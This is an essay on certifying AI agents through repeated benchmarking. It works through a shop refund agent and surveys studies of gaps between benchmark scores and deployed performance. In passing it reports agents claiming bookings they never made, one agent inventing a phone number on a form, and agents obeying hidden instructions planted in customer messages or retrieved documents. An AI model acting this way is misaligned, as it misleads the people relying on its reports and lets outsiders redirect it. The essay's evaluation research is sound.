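# Certifying AI agents by repeated benchmarking, and what a certificate can promise

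## What it means to certify an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model together with the software, tools, memory and permissions that let it carry out tasks in several steps. Certifying an agent means testing a named version of it against written requirements and publicly stating that it met them. Other people can check this statement, and the issuing body can renew or withdraw it. The practice comes from testing manufactured goods, and it suits agents less well because the same agent can handle the same request differently on two occasions, and a change to one component can alter the whole agent's behavior.

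Suppose a shop owner wants an agent to read customers' complaints, look up their orders and issue refunds when the returns policy allows them. Before connecting it to the payment system, she wants to know whether it will do the job. The vendor can show her a successful demonstration and perhaps a high score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. She still doesn't know how often the agent will pay someone who never bought anything or turn away someone with a valid claim. She could run her own trials, but a small shop has few test cases and nobody to write more, and every other shop considering the same agent would be repeating the work. A certificate is supposed to make these separate trials unnecessary.

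### Model, agent and instance

An AI agent runs on a model, the trained network that produces text. The model cannot issue a refund by itself. A vendor turns it into an agent by adding a scaffold, the software around the model that gives it instructions, tools and memory. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, points out that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the scaffold and the model together.

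Two vendors can build refund agents on the same model that carry quite different risks. In one agent, the payment tool rejects any amount above $100, regardless of the model's output. In the other, the limit is only a sentence in the instructions, which the model has to follow every time. A certificate for the model would apply equally to both agents, so a shop could not learn about this difference from it.

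*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls the copy that runs in the shop an agent instance. An instance is the model and its supporting software as set up for one user, with its own interaction history, memory and available tools. Chan and colleagues compare instances to the running processes of a single program. Two shops may license the same version of the refund agent. Six months later, one instance may have a long memory of a generous manager's decisions, and the other shop's staff may have connected theirs to a loyalty-points system that nobody tested. Chan and colleagues think such differences can justify treating instances of the same agent differently.

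So a claim has to apply to the right level, which may be the model, the agent or the instance. Whether the refund agent would help a customer forge a receipt depends largely on the model. Whether it can pay out more than $100 depends on the agent, and whether an employee looks at every refund above $50 depends on the shop's instance. A testing body will presumably examine fresh copies of a version, so the shop will have to establish that its own copy matches the tested one. Chan and colleagues list how to do that as an open question.

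People don't agree on a definition of "agent", and agreement would not settle what it means to certify one. In *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, their summary of a workshop at the Brookings Institution, Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) report that some people define agents by tool use, others by the capacity to perceive, plan and act, and others also require continual learning. Tabassi and colleagues think it is more useful to ask what functions a system can perform and how it fails. That seems right for certification, because an issuer who lists the model, scaffold, tools and permissions does not need a theory of agency.

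### Tests, audits and certificates

Anthropic's guide includes a sketch of a refund test in which the agent deals with a frustrated customer and several scoring rules apply to the same conversation. One rule checks that the shop's systems show the ticket resolved and the refund processed at the end. Another checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, processed a refund of no more than 100, and sent a confirmation. A language model grades the conversation for empathy, a clear explanation, and answers based on the policy the agent looked up. The agent has at most ten turns.

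The check on the final state matters because an agent can say it has done something it hasn't. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by telling the customer the flight is booked, when the evaluation should score whether the database contains a reservation.

A benchmark for refund agents would hold many such tasks, including some where the right answer is to refuse. The test harness is the software that presents the tasks to the agent, runs it and records the outcome. (Anthropic calls this the evaluation harness and calls the scaffold the agent harness, so "harness" alone is ambiguous.) Automated benchmarks are common and comparatively inexpensive to run. However, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces the January 2026 draft guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, acknowledges that they cannot meet every objective an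 evaluator might have.

An audit is broader than a test. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for the field's vocabulary, defines an audit as a process of obtaining relevant information about an object and evaluating it objectively to determine how far the object meets requirements set beforehand. An auditor of the refund agent might run no benchmark and instead read a month of payment logs or find out whether the vendor retests the agent after each update.

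Tests and audits produce evidence. A certificate is the statement issued after a certifier has reviewed that evidence and decided that it shows the agent meets the requirements. The certifier may or may not run the tests itself. In ISO/IEC's vocabulary, the name of the statement depends on who issues it. A statement from the vendor is a declaration. Certification comes from a third party, which is independent of the vendor and has no user's interest in the product. A shop that tests the agent for its own purposes is a second party, and the standard has no term for a second party's statement. Accreditation is a statement by another body that the certifier is competent and impartial.

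ISO/IEC warns that the assurance a certificate gives is not by itself a contractual or other legal guarantee. If a shop's certified agent sends money to a fraudster, the certificate alone does not give the shop a claim against anyone.

### The form of a certificate

Any certificate for an agent can take the following form:

> Issuer *I* states that version *V* has property *P* under conditions *C*, on evidence *E*, until *T*.

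For the shop, an invented but realistic case would be this:

For example, an independent laboratory might issue a *refund certificate* stating that version 3.2 of a shop's refund agent reaches the decision required by the shop's written policy in at least 95% of attempts. The certificate covers requests in English about orders of up to $100, when the agent has read access to order records and a payment tool that rejects larger amounts. The laboratory bases this claim on ten attempts at each of 200 tasks. The certificate is valid until 31 March or until the vendor changes the model, whichever comes first.

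A certificate's usefulness depends heavily on the property *P* that the issuer chooses. A 95% success rate allows fifty wrong decisions in a month of a thousand requests, and it doesn't separate refunds wrongly paid from refunds wrongly refused, which harm the shop in different ways. A success rate may also be the wrong property, or only part of the right one. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on agents that act through their users' accounts, argues that certification should also establish whether the agent stays within its authorised limits and leaves a reviewable record. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), the certified property is a level of autonomy, such as consulting the user before acting.

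The conditions *C* are the stated tasks, tools, permissions and circumstances to which the certificate applies, together called the operating envelope. *Delegation Rights* proposes defining the envelope task by task, so that permission to compare product listings does not extend to making payments. By the same reasoning, a certificate for answering questions about refunds would not cover issuing them. *C* is easy to leave out. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) calls for a signed record of the agent's identifier, its capability tier, its benchmark scores, the auditor's identity, the date, and the conditions of expiry. This list covers most of the form but has no separate entry for the tasks and tools to which the scores apply. As for *V*, proposals differ in how tightly they tie a certificate to particular software, and *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*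 (2026) would let any change of code or model cancel it.

However the certificate is worded, a gap remains between *E* and *P*, because the evidence is a record of past attempts and the shop cares about next month's refunds. ISO/IEC distinguishes verification, which confirms claims about events that have already occurred or results already obtained, from validation, which confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. The laboratory can verify that the agent passed 95% of its attempts. It can at best validate the claim that the agent will do about as well in the shop, and showing that a claim is plausible is much weaker than showing that it is true.

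"Verification" has another meaning in the technology that would probably carry such certificates. *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2024), a draft web standard, describes digitally signed statements that an issuer makes about a subject and that any recipient can check by machine. Checking one establishes that the issuer made the statement, that nobody has altered it, and that it is still current. As Sporny and colleagues say explicitly, it does not establish that the statement is true. The shop's software could confirm that the refund certificate is authentic, unexpired and unrevoked, but the owner would learn nothing from this about how well the laboratory tested. The format also does not require an issuer to show its evidence. Dublin Core's *Verifiable Credentials* lists the issuer, the subject and the cryptographic proof as required components, and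 evidence, expiry date and a pointer for checking revocation as optional.

Two other kinds of certificate, one for people and one for organisations, have similar names, and the owner may well come across them first. Certiprof's *AI Agent Manager Professional Certification (AIAM™)* is for people. It is an online exam of 40 multiple-choice questions, open to anyone, and the credential lasts a year. NVIDIA, the chip maker, offers a more technical certificate for people who build agents, valid for two years. For organisations, ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for managing AI work. An auditor certifies the organisation's management system, or just that of a single department, according to AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*. A vendor could hold this certificate, employ a manager who passed the exam, and still sell a refund agent that pays the wrong people. Either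 certificate may be some evidence of care, but neither certifies a version *V* of an agent.

### The proposal in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*

Developers mostly try to make agents safe by changing the agents themselves, through training and instructions. Chan and colleagues think society will also need systems outside the agents, much as road safety needs traffic lights as well as driving lessons. One such system is certification, which they define as tools for making, verifying and revoking claims about an agent or an instance, so that people can look at the claims before dealing with the agent. They compare these to the certificates a browser uses to check who controls a website's domain. The claims might come from a user, the company that deploys the agent, or an outside auditor. They use "verification" to cover both whether a claim is true and whether the certificate belongs to the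 agent at hand.

They give four examples of what a certificate might contain:

- The tools the agent can access. For the refund agent, this would include the payment tool.
- Its capabilities, after any modifications made since the model's original training. Their thought is that a weaker agent may be easier for a stronger one to manipulate by prompt injection, which means planting text that the agent then treats as an instruction. To certify this an auditor would probably need the agent's activity logs, and how to analyse those without breaching privacy is an unsolved problem.
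- The level of autonomy with which it may act. They add that an agent under regular human oversight is not necessarily more trustworthy.
- How it handles sensitive information, for instance whether it deletes a customer's details after use.

None of these examples addresses the shop's question, which is whether the agent gets refunds right. Most of them concern how someone has set the agent up, which an auditor could in principle check by inspection. "It gets refunds right" is a claim about behaviour across many cases, and only repeated testing can support it. Chan and colleagues observe that a buyer can sometimes do without a general claim about reliability because she can check each piece of work, for example by running tests on the code that a programming agent delivers. The shop could likewise have an employee approve every refund, but that would automate less of the work than it wanted.

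Chan and colleagues expect certificates to build trust between parties who would otherwise hesitate to deal with each other's agents. They also hope for races to the top, since developers have a reason to build agents with a desirable property if people can choose to deal only with agents certified for it. This depends on buyers being able to tell a strict certificate from a lax one, and Chan and colleagues mention the TRUSTe privacy seals for websites, whose issuer often skipped the checks it claimed to make. Certificates could also help people seek recourse. If a customer's message contained a hidden instruction and the refund agent obeyed it, an auditor's certificate that this happened could support a request to reverse the payment. Such a claim concerns a past event in a single instance, so it is much easier to establish than a claim about what a version will do.

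They say that to avoid misplaced trust, a certificate should claim only what current science gives people a practical way to find out about the agent. Their example of a claim that may not meet this condition is a useful bound on whether an agent will ever violate a safety constraint. A laboratory can know that the refund agent paid correctly in 1,900 of 2,000 attempts, but it cannot know in the same way that the agent will never pay a fraudster. Certifying that it never will would give the shop a false sense of security.

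One could certify companies instead of agents, such as a cloud provider that commits to running only agents that meet certain safety standards. Chan and colleagues doubt that this would work if large numbers of users modify and deploy their own agents. Vendors can make claims without a certificate, but buyers often can't assess those claims. Chan and colleagues list as open research questions how to check the claims in a certificate, when an issuer should revoke one, and what recourse there should be if one contains a mistake.

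One way to test claims about an agent's behaviour is a benchmarking pipeline, a repeatable process that runs from choosing tasks to reaching a verdict. Certification built on it has seven stages. For the refund agent, the certifier would define the agent's version and operating envelope, sample tasks that resemble the shop's requests, run the agent on each task many times, score the attempts, decide whether the results meet the requirement, issue the certificate, and renew it by testing again when it expires or the agent changes.

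## How benchmark results differ from performance in deployment

A benchmarking pipeline is worth its cost only if an agent's results in testing carry over to its later work. The capability assessment gap is the difference between what an agent appears able to do in tests and what it does in deployment. (The phrase is a convenient description and not an established term.)

Discussions of the gap often conflate three comparisons, though the same agent can do well on one and poorly on another. The shop's refund agent might score 95% on a benchmark but decide only 80% of real customers' requests correctly. It might decide a request correctly but write a reply so stiff that the owner rewrites it before sending. Or it might satisfy the owner on every request while refunds still take a week, because an employee has to open each returned parcel before the shop pays.

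The evidence comes mainly from software development, and most of it concerns whether people accept agents' work. On the whole, agents do worse there than their benchmark scores suggest. One large study follows programmers' extra output through to finished products. No published study seems to have directly measured how well a benchmark score predicts an agent's success rate in a deployment, although buyers would like a certificate to support that prediction.

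### Benchmark scores and success on real tasks

A benchmark task for the refund agent comes with an order record, a written policy and one right answer. A real customer may complain about two orders in the same message, and the owner may expect leniency towards regular customers without having written that down. *AlphaEval* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of 94 tasks drawn from production requirements, describes similar differences: production tasks leave much unstated, experts judge the results by several criteria at once, and the requirements keep changing after the benchmark is built.

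Measuring the gap between benchmark and deployment performance requires a benchmark score on the relevant kind of task and a success rate in deployment, both for the same agent. Many organisations that run agents don't have the benchmark score. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 teams whose agents were in production or in a pilot, and a survey of 306 people who build agents. Its main survey figures come from the 86 respondents whose systems had also reached one of those stages. The research ran from April to November 2025, and the interviewed teams that named their models mostly used the best then available, such as Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3.

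Fifteen of the 20 teams evaluated their agents without a benchmark set. They relied on user feedback, monitoring of the running agent, and A/B tests, in which some users get one version and others get another. The other five teams built their own benchmarks. One started from scratch with answers labelled by experts, and four reused material such as logs and support tickets.

The teams had practical reasons for this. Regulated fields have little public data, and collecting and labelling test cases can take months. A vendor whose clients each have their own tools and local ways of speaking cannot use one benchmark for all of them. Sometimes the right answer arrives too late to use in testing. One team's agent helps clinicians obtain approval from insurers, and the team learns of the agent's mistakes through financial losses or delays for patients.

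Most teams rely on human review instead of a benchmark. Only 31 survey respondents answered the question about evaluation methods. Of these, 74% had people check the agent's outputs, 52% used a language model as a judge, and 42% used fixed rules. Every interviewed team that used a language model as a judge also had people review its work, typically the answers it judged with low confidence and a random sample of the rest.

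The teams also limit what their agents can do alone. In the survey, 68% of deployed agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes. One company's agent for investigating system failures can only write reports for engineers and cannot change anything itself. So where these agents do well, it is partly because someone catches their mistakes. A success rate from such a deployment measures the agent and its reviewers together, and it would be a poor guide to how the agent would perform without them.

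Pan and colleagues found their interviewees through professional contacts and further introductions, and some companies' policies ruled out taking part. The main results exclude teams whose agents never reached a pilot. Pan and colleagues ask readers to treat the findings as qualitative evidence, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. They also did not compare test scores with results in use, so the study helps explain why the gap is hard to measure but does not estimate its size. Newer models can break an agent's workflow because its instructions and tests were developed around the old model's behavior, and at least one team keeps older models running for this reason. A newer model can presumably score higher on public benchmarks and still make a particular agent perform worse.

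*How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) comes closest to comparing benchmark results with performance in deployment. The researchers changed the model inside a software agent and checked whether changes in users' ratings across task categories matched changes in benchmark scores. The correlation was moderate (0.66) when Claude Sonnet 4 replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7. It was −0.11 when GPT-5 replaced Claude Sonnet 4, so benchmark gains in a category did not help predict higher ratings there. The two measures agreed best for writing tests and administrative work, and less well for bug fixing, which many coding benchmarks focus on. The analysis is exploratory and covers only three models from 2025, and users' ratings are not success rates. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that a relationship found for one model change will hold for the next.

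In measurement theory, predictive validity is how well a test forecasts performance outside the test. Tabassi and colleagues list it among the open research problems for agents. They write that if benchmark performance does not reliably predict deployed behaviour, obtaining the evidence needed to certify agents will remain an open challenge. They recommend pilots and monitored trials with real users alongside benchmarks.

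*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) proposes judging agent benchmarks by their predictive validity. Evaluators would rank agents on one set of tasks, rank them again under other conditions, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings. The other conditions could be previously unused tasks, a different subset of the benchmark, or tasks designed to make agents fail. The paper acknowledges that the proposal is still untested. Even a high correlation would not fully establish how well the rankings predict performance in deployment, because new benchmark tasks may still differ from the requests of, for example, a shop's customers.

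*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) compares several ways of predicting agents' results on eight benchmarks and finds that rankings hold up better than absolute scores. If the same pattern extends to deployment, benchmark rankings would help a shop choose between two vendors. They would be less useful to a certifier, because the 95% in the refund certificate is an absolute score, and knowing that the agent is better than its rivals would not establish it.

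### Passing a test and being accepted

Acceptance is easiest to study in software because open-source projects record it. A programmer proposes a change by submitting a pull request, and the project's maintainers either merge or reject it. Benchmarks usually use automated tests in place of the maintainers.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measures how this substitution affects the score. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. It paid four maintainers from three of those projects to review 296 changes written by agents. About nine in ten of the changes had passed the benchmark's tests. The agents ran on three older Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, and on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers did not know who or what had written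 each change.

Maintainers can be fussy or inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 changes that human programmers had written and the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of these, and METR expressed every result as a share of that figure. For example, if maintainers would merge 34% of an agent's changes, its adjusted score is 50%. The agents' acceptance rate was on average 35 percentage points below their benchmark score before this adjustment and 24 points below after it. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

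Some of the rejected changes did not solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The 24-point difference therefore comes partly from mistakes that the tests missed and partly from requirements they never covered. Better tests could reduce the first part, but the second would remain at least until someone wrote down the maintainers' expectations.

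METR does not claim to have found a limit on what agents can do, because it thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The agents also had only one attempt each and got no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a change after a review. METR found weak evidence that acceptance was improving more slowly than benchmark scores, but the evidence mostly disappeared when METR looked only at the best model of each period. All of these models are at least a year old, and METR notes that newer ones might perform differently.

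The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that their projects had once accepted. If people disagree that much about finished human work, acceptance is a noisy standard, and a certifier who switched from automated tests to human judges would replace one kind of error with another.

Public records allow much larger comparisons, though these are harder to interpret. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) covers about 199,000 pull requests by people and 39,000 by agents, all concerning files that configure servers and cloud services. Maintainers merged 78.9% of the pull requests by people and 87.4% of those by agents whose role was not disclosed. But when the researchers compared pull requests within the same project and adjusted for size and date, the merge rate was 4.0 points lower for undisclosed agents than for people, and 10.4 points lower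 for disclosed agents.

Both sets of figures can be right if agents work disproportionately in projects that merge nearly everything. This might happen because people who run agents on their own projects can approve the work themselves. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reports that such approvals usually take minutes and leave no review. A shop owner who read that maintainers had merged 87% of agents' work would therefore learn little about how often it was accepted when someone examined it.

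Rejection is also an imperfect measure of failure. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites an analysis in which only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests showed a clear failure by the agent. Another study it cites found no record of human review for 61.4% of agents' pull requests. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises earlier work in which reviewers often abandoned a request or rejected it because it duplicated another. In a fairer comparison than most, from the same summary, maintainers merged pull requests made with Claude Code less often than human ones from the same authors and projects.

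*Merged, Not Measured* follows 1,105 changes in which agents claimed to make software faster. Since May 2025, maintainers have accepted between 53% and 69% of them each month, mostly without explaining their decisions. The researchers also ran some of the rejected changes, and most of the claimed improvements failed. Many of the rejections in this sample were therefore probably deserved, whatever the maintainers' reasons. These studies of public projects pool different agents and model versions over many months, so their figures do not give the success rate of any one system.

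Outside programming, the best-known measure of acceptance is the Remote Labor Index, a collection of freelance projects on which people judge whether a client would accept the agent's work as a finished commission. When researchers released it, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. These three also had stronger scaffolds than their predecessors, so the models alone may not account for the rise. The figures are low compared with many benchmark scores but are rising quickly, so any estimate of the gap will soon be out of date. They also come from evaluators standing in for clients, so they don't directly measure whether real clients would accept the work.

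The person who asked for the work can also judge it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two research papers that their authors had submitted to a leading machine-learning conference but not yet published. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other how to detect when tabular data no longer resembles what a model was built to handle. The agent got six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credits for computing, and open access to the web, where it could not look up the answers because the findings were unpublished. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

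The agent did all of the engineering. It reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed beforehand did not expect this. The authors still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. In one run, the agent tried a few ideas on small or hand-picked datasets, saw them fail, and concluded that no such idea could work. The author who reviewed the resulting paper called this conclusion "a huge leap". AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same faults while the agent was still writing, but it added caveats and carried on. It also stopped with more than half of its model budget unspent and exceeded the conference's page limit.

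Kirgis and colleagues note that agents have beaten human experts on some research tasks with a fixed numerical target. An agent can do well when it can use a program to check whether it is getting closer, and do badly when it has to decide for itself what would count as an answer. Almost all benchmark tasks are of the first kind, because they have to be scored. If this explains the gap between benchmark results and performance in deployment, the gap should be widest for work in which judging the result is most of the difficulty, and fairly narrow for work like handling refunds under a clear policy.

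Two papers is a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they might have undervalued a different approach after spending months on their own. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, and saw nearly all the same failures, which makes it less likely that the original scaffold caused them. They have released the reviews and, for the paper that is now public, the agent's work, so that other experts can judge both.

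### From individual output to an organisation's results

An organisation may gain less than it hoped from an agent even when the agent's work is good and people accept it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied this with data on more than 100,000 programmers who use GitHub, the largest code-sharing site. They used Microsoft's records and public activity to identify when each programmer began using an AI tool. They then matched each one with a similarly active programmer in the same calendar week a year earlier and compared what the two did next.

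The tools spanned three generations: GitHub Copilot when it only completed lines of code, agents that work alongside the programmer (Copilot, Claude and Codex), and agents that finish a task alone (Copilot and Codex). Programmers with all three made 180% more commits (saved sets of code changes), worked on 50% more projects, and published 30% more releases (finished versions that other people can install). Demirer and colleagues also found that, in four large marketplaces for apps and browser extensions, the number of new apps had risen but people's total use of new apps in their first three months had not.

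Their explanation is that people still have to review and release whatever the agents write. A simple version of their model shows how strong this effect can be. Let X be the amount of code coming in, H the human effort that goes into reviewing and releasing it, and Y the finished software. If for simplicity the two inputs carry equal weight, then

> Y = (½X^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25, which gives ρ = −3. If X and H both start at 1, Y is also 1. Raising X to 2.8, the estimated effect on commits, raises Y only to about 1.24, and an unlimited supply of code would raise it to about 1.26. The full model has several such stages in a row, and in each one a more productive agent hardly helps once people are the bottleneck.

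The study by Demirer and colleagues covers models and tools from 2022 to 2026 and does not isolate the effect of any one of them. Programmers choose when to adopt a tool, and they may do so just as they are starting something ambitious. The researchers try to rule this out by matching on earlier activity and by applying the same method to coding tools without AI. They can judge software quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads. They also leave out software that companies write for their own use, so their evidence about programmers and public projects is relevant to an organisation's results but does not measure them directly.

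The evidence on whether AI makes individual programmers more productive is mixed. In a randomised trial that METR published in 2025, experienced open-source developers took longer over their work when they used AI, and Demirer and colleagues put the loss of productivity at 19%. Other studies they cite find gains of 35% to 40% from similar tools. The trial's result surprised METR and many others, because the best models of the time could complete 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. METR now finds it slightly less surprising, given the low acceptance rate of code that passes the tests.

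Not all of this is a flaw in benchmarks, since a test of whether the refund agent decides correctly is not meant to forecast how many parcels an employee can open in a day. But if checking the agent's work is the shop's bottleneck, a certificate would help most by letting the owner check less, which is also when an overstated certificate would harm her most.

### When benchmarks score agents too low

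So far the agents have mostly done worse in the field than in tests, but they can also do better. An agent that can do a task may fail it on a benchmark because a website requires proof that the user is human, or because a service limits how many requests it can make. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue that obstacles like these cause benchmarks to miss some of what agents can do.

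Results also differ because a benchmark has to run many tasks, so it can spend only a modest amount on each attempt. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites an analysis of cybersecurity tests in which performance kept rising with the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model could read and write, up to 50 million. Each doubling of that number added about the same amount to performance. A test that stops early will therefore understate what an agent can do when its user lets it run longer. This matters little for refunds, because no shop would use 50 million tokens on a $40 order, but it could matter a great deal for an agent that searches a company's network for weaknesses.

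Kapoor and colleagues propose supplementing benchmarks with "open-world evaluations", which give an agent one or a few long tasks, usually in a live setting with real services. People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test, provided they record what they did. The researchers then read the agent's logs closely instead of computing an average score.

In the first trial, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. Two rehearsals had removed faults in the set-up. The agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, published a privacy policy, filled in Apple's forms and submitted the app in about 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later. People stepped in five times, four of them because of Apple's rules or a crash in the supporting software. A benchmark would have had to remove such obstacles or count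 them as failures by the agent. The fifth was the agent's fault, because it forgot where to find the login details it had been given. The trial cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had replied.

Close reading revealed problems that a pass mark would have hidden. The agent made up a phone number for Apple's form, although it had earlier asked for help with other details. Apple accepted the app even though its sound switch does nothing and its advertised screenshot has visible formatting errors. Acceptance was a lenient standard in this case, whereas METR's maintainers were stricter than the tests, so a certifier using acceptance as evidence would have to know how carefully the reviewer had checked.

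This method establishes very little about how often an agent will succeed. A single success like this one could come from an agent that fails four attempts out of five. Kapoor and colleagues accept that a few runs cannot rank agents, since the same agent may vary more between runs than two agents differ from each other. Other researchers will struggle to repeat the trial, because Apple's process and the web will have changed. Help from people makes it harder to tell how much the agent did by itself. Close reading of the logs is also limited, because those of a long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens. Kapoor and colleagues recommend also reporting, where affordable, how success depends on the number of attempts or the money spent.

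The claim that benchmarks underestimate agents concerns what an agent can do at its best, with enough money and someone to remove obstacles. That matters to a regulator who wants early warning of misuse, but the shop owner cares about how the agent performs on an ordinary day. An agent may be able to do more than its benchmark score suggests and still do it less dependably, so the evidence that benchmarks underestimate agents need not conflict with the evidence that they overestimate them.

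It is sometimes wrong to discount an incidental obstacle. If the courier's website asks the refund agent at midnight to prove it is human, and nobody is there to help, the customer does not get her money. A benchmark that counts this as a failure matches the shop's situation, whereas an evaluation in which a researcher steps in matches that of a shop with a night shift. The better guide depends on who will be available to help while the agent is working, and a certifier would have to specify that in the operating envelope before running any tests.

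## Defining the system and choosing the tasks

Before running any tests, a certifier has to write down exactly what it is testing. The names of the product and its model are not enough, because settings that a buyer never sees can change the results a great deal. For the refund agent, the description might look like this:

| Component | Entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, and how much reasoning it may do before answering |
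| Scaffold | Version 3.2, including how it shortens a conversation that has grown too long |
| Prompts | Full text of the instructions, with the returns policy |
| Tools | Order lookup and payment, each with a version number |
| Memory | Nothing kept from one customer to the next |
| Permissions | Read access to orders; payments of up to $100 |
| Human oversight | An employee approves refunds above $50 from nine to five; nobody at night |

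A shop can compare its own copy with this description line by line, down to the hours when an employee is available.

### How much the scaffold matters

The scaffold's entry can decide whether an agent passes. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with another, both published on the same day.

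The games were the same on both. What differed was how much the model could remember between moves. On the Standard harness, it keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it condenses the conversation when it gets long. (ARC Prize calls both set-ups harnesses, but the difference is in the scaffold.)

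The two best scores also come from different reasoning settings. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness at the maximum setting and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter at a lower setting, "high". At "high", it scored 54.8% on the Standard harness. With reasoning set to "none", it scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter. Raising the setting from "none" to "low" halved the score on the Standard harness, from 35.2% to 17.5%, but slightly raised it on the Provider Adapter. This difference may be partly due to chance, but it is a reason not to assume that a setting has the same effect in every scaffold. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, and the 62.7% run cost about $26,000.

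OpenAI had described a similar effect two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the benchmark's public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% after OpenAI changed two harness settings to match those in its own products. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's later results with Astra also suggest this effect.

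ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score because the Standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. People easily confuse the two. TNW, a technology news site, had printed a widely repeated comparison between 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its later article, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, traces the first figure to the Provider Adapter and the second to the Standard harness, where Astra's best score was 62.7%.

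A certifier is in a simpler position than ARC Prize, because the shop will use one particular scaffold and only needs results for that one. A neutral harness might understate the performance of a refund agent whose own scaffold keeps track of long conversations well. If the vendor supplied a better scaffold for the test than it sells to shops, the results would overstate the agent's performance.

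The scaffold affects safety as well as scores. In *Beyond Benchmark Islands*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same five simulated tools and 100 invented scenarios, many with traps such as an instruction hidden in a retrieved document. They then added two safeguards: a wrapper that marks everything a tool returns as untrusted data, and a gate that stops risky actions such as sending messages. The failure rate, weighted by severity, fell for all 13 models, but by very different amounts. It fell from 48% to zero for GPT-oss-120B, but only from 46% to 44% for Qwen3-32B, because most of Qwen3-32B's failures came from users openly asking for confidential data or biased decisions, which the wrapper was not designed to stop. So a certifier cannot approve a model and a set of safeguards separately and infer that the combination is safe.

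Faults can also occur in parts of the system outside the AI model. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* describes an agent that screened new customers at a Vietnamese bank. The agent missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a rule for converting names removed the accents from Vietnamese names. Testing the model alone would probably not have revealed this fault.

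The certifier also has to decide what counts as part of the system being certified. Suppose the refund agent starts exchanging messages with another agent that manages the shop's stock. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that agents that are safe individually may be unsafe together. One agent can pass its mistakes to the next, and agents built on similar models can fail on the same inputs, which makes them poor checks on each other. Engineers have methods for using verified components to draw conclusions about a whole system, but *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance* points out that these methods assume a component always responds to the same message in the same way. A certifier could test the two agents together as one system or exclude contact with other agents from the certificate.

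### The operating envelope

Besides identifying the agent, the certifier has to define the work the agent may do. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance*, a paper from June 2026, offers the most formal definition of an operating envelope. It writes the envelope of an agent as a list of five parts:

> E = ⟨Π, Σ, Φ, Γ, Λ⟩

- Π is the permission boundary, the set of actions the agent may take. The refund agent may look up an order, pay up to $100 and pass a case to an employee.
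- Σ is the domain scope, the subjects it may reason about. These would include returns and deliveries but not, for example, whether a product is safe for children.
- Φ is the set of safety properties, which must hold on every run. One might be that the agent never refunds the same purchase twice.
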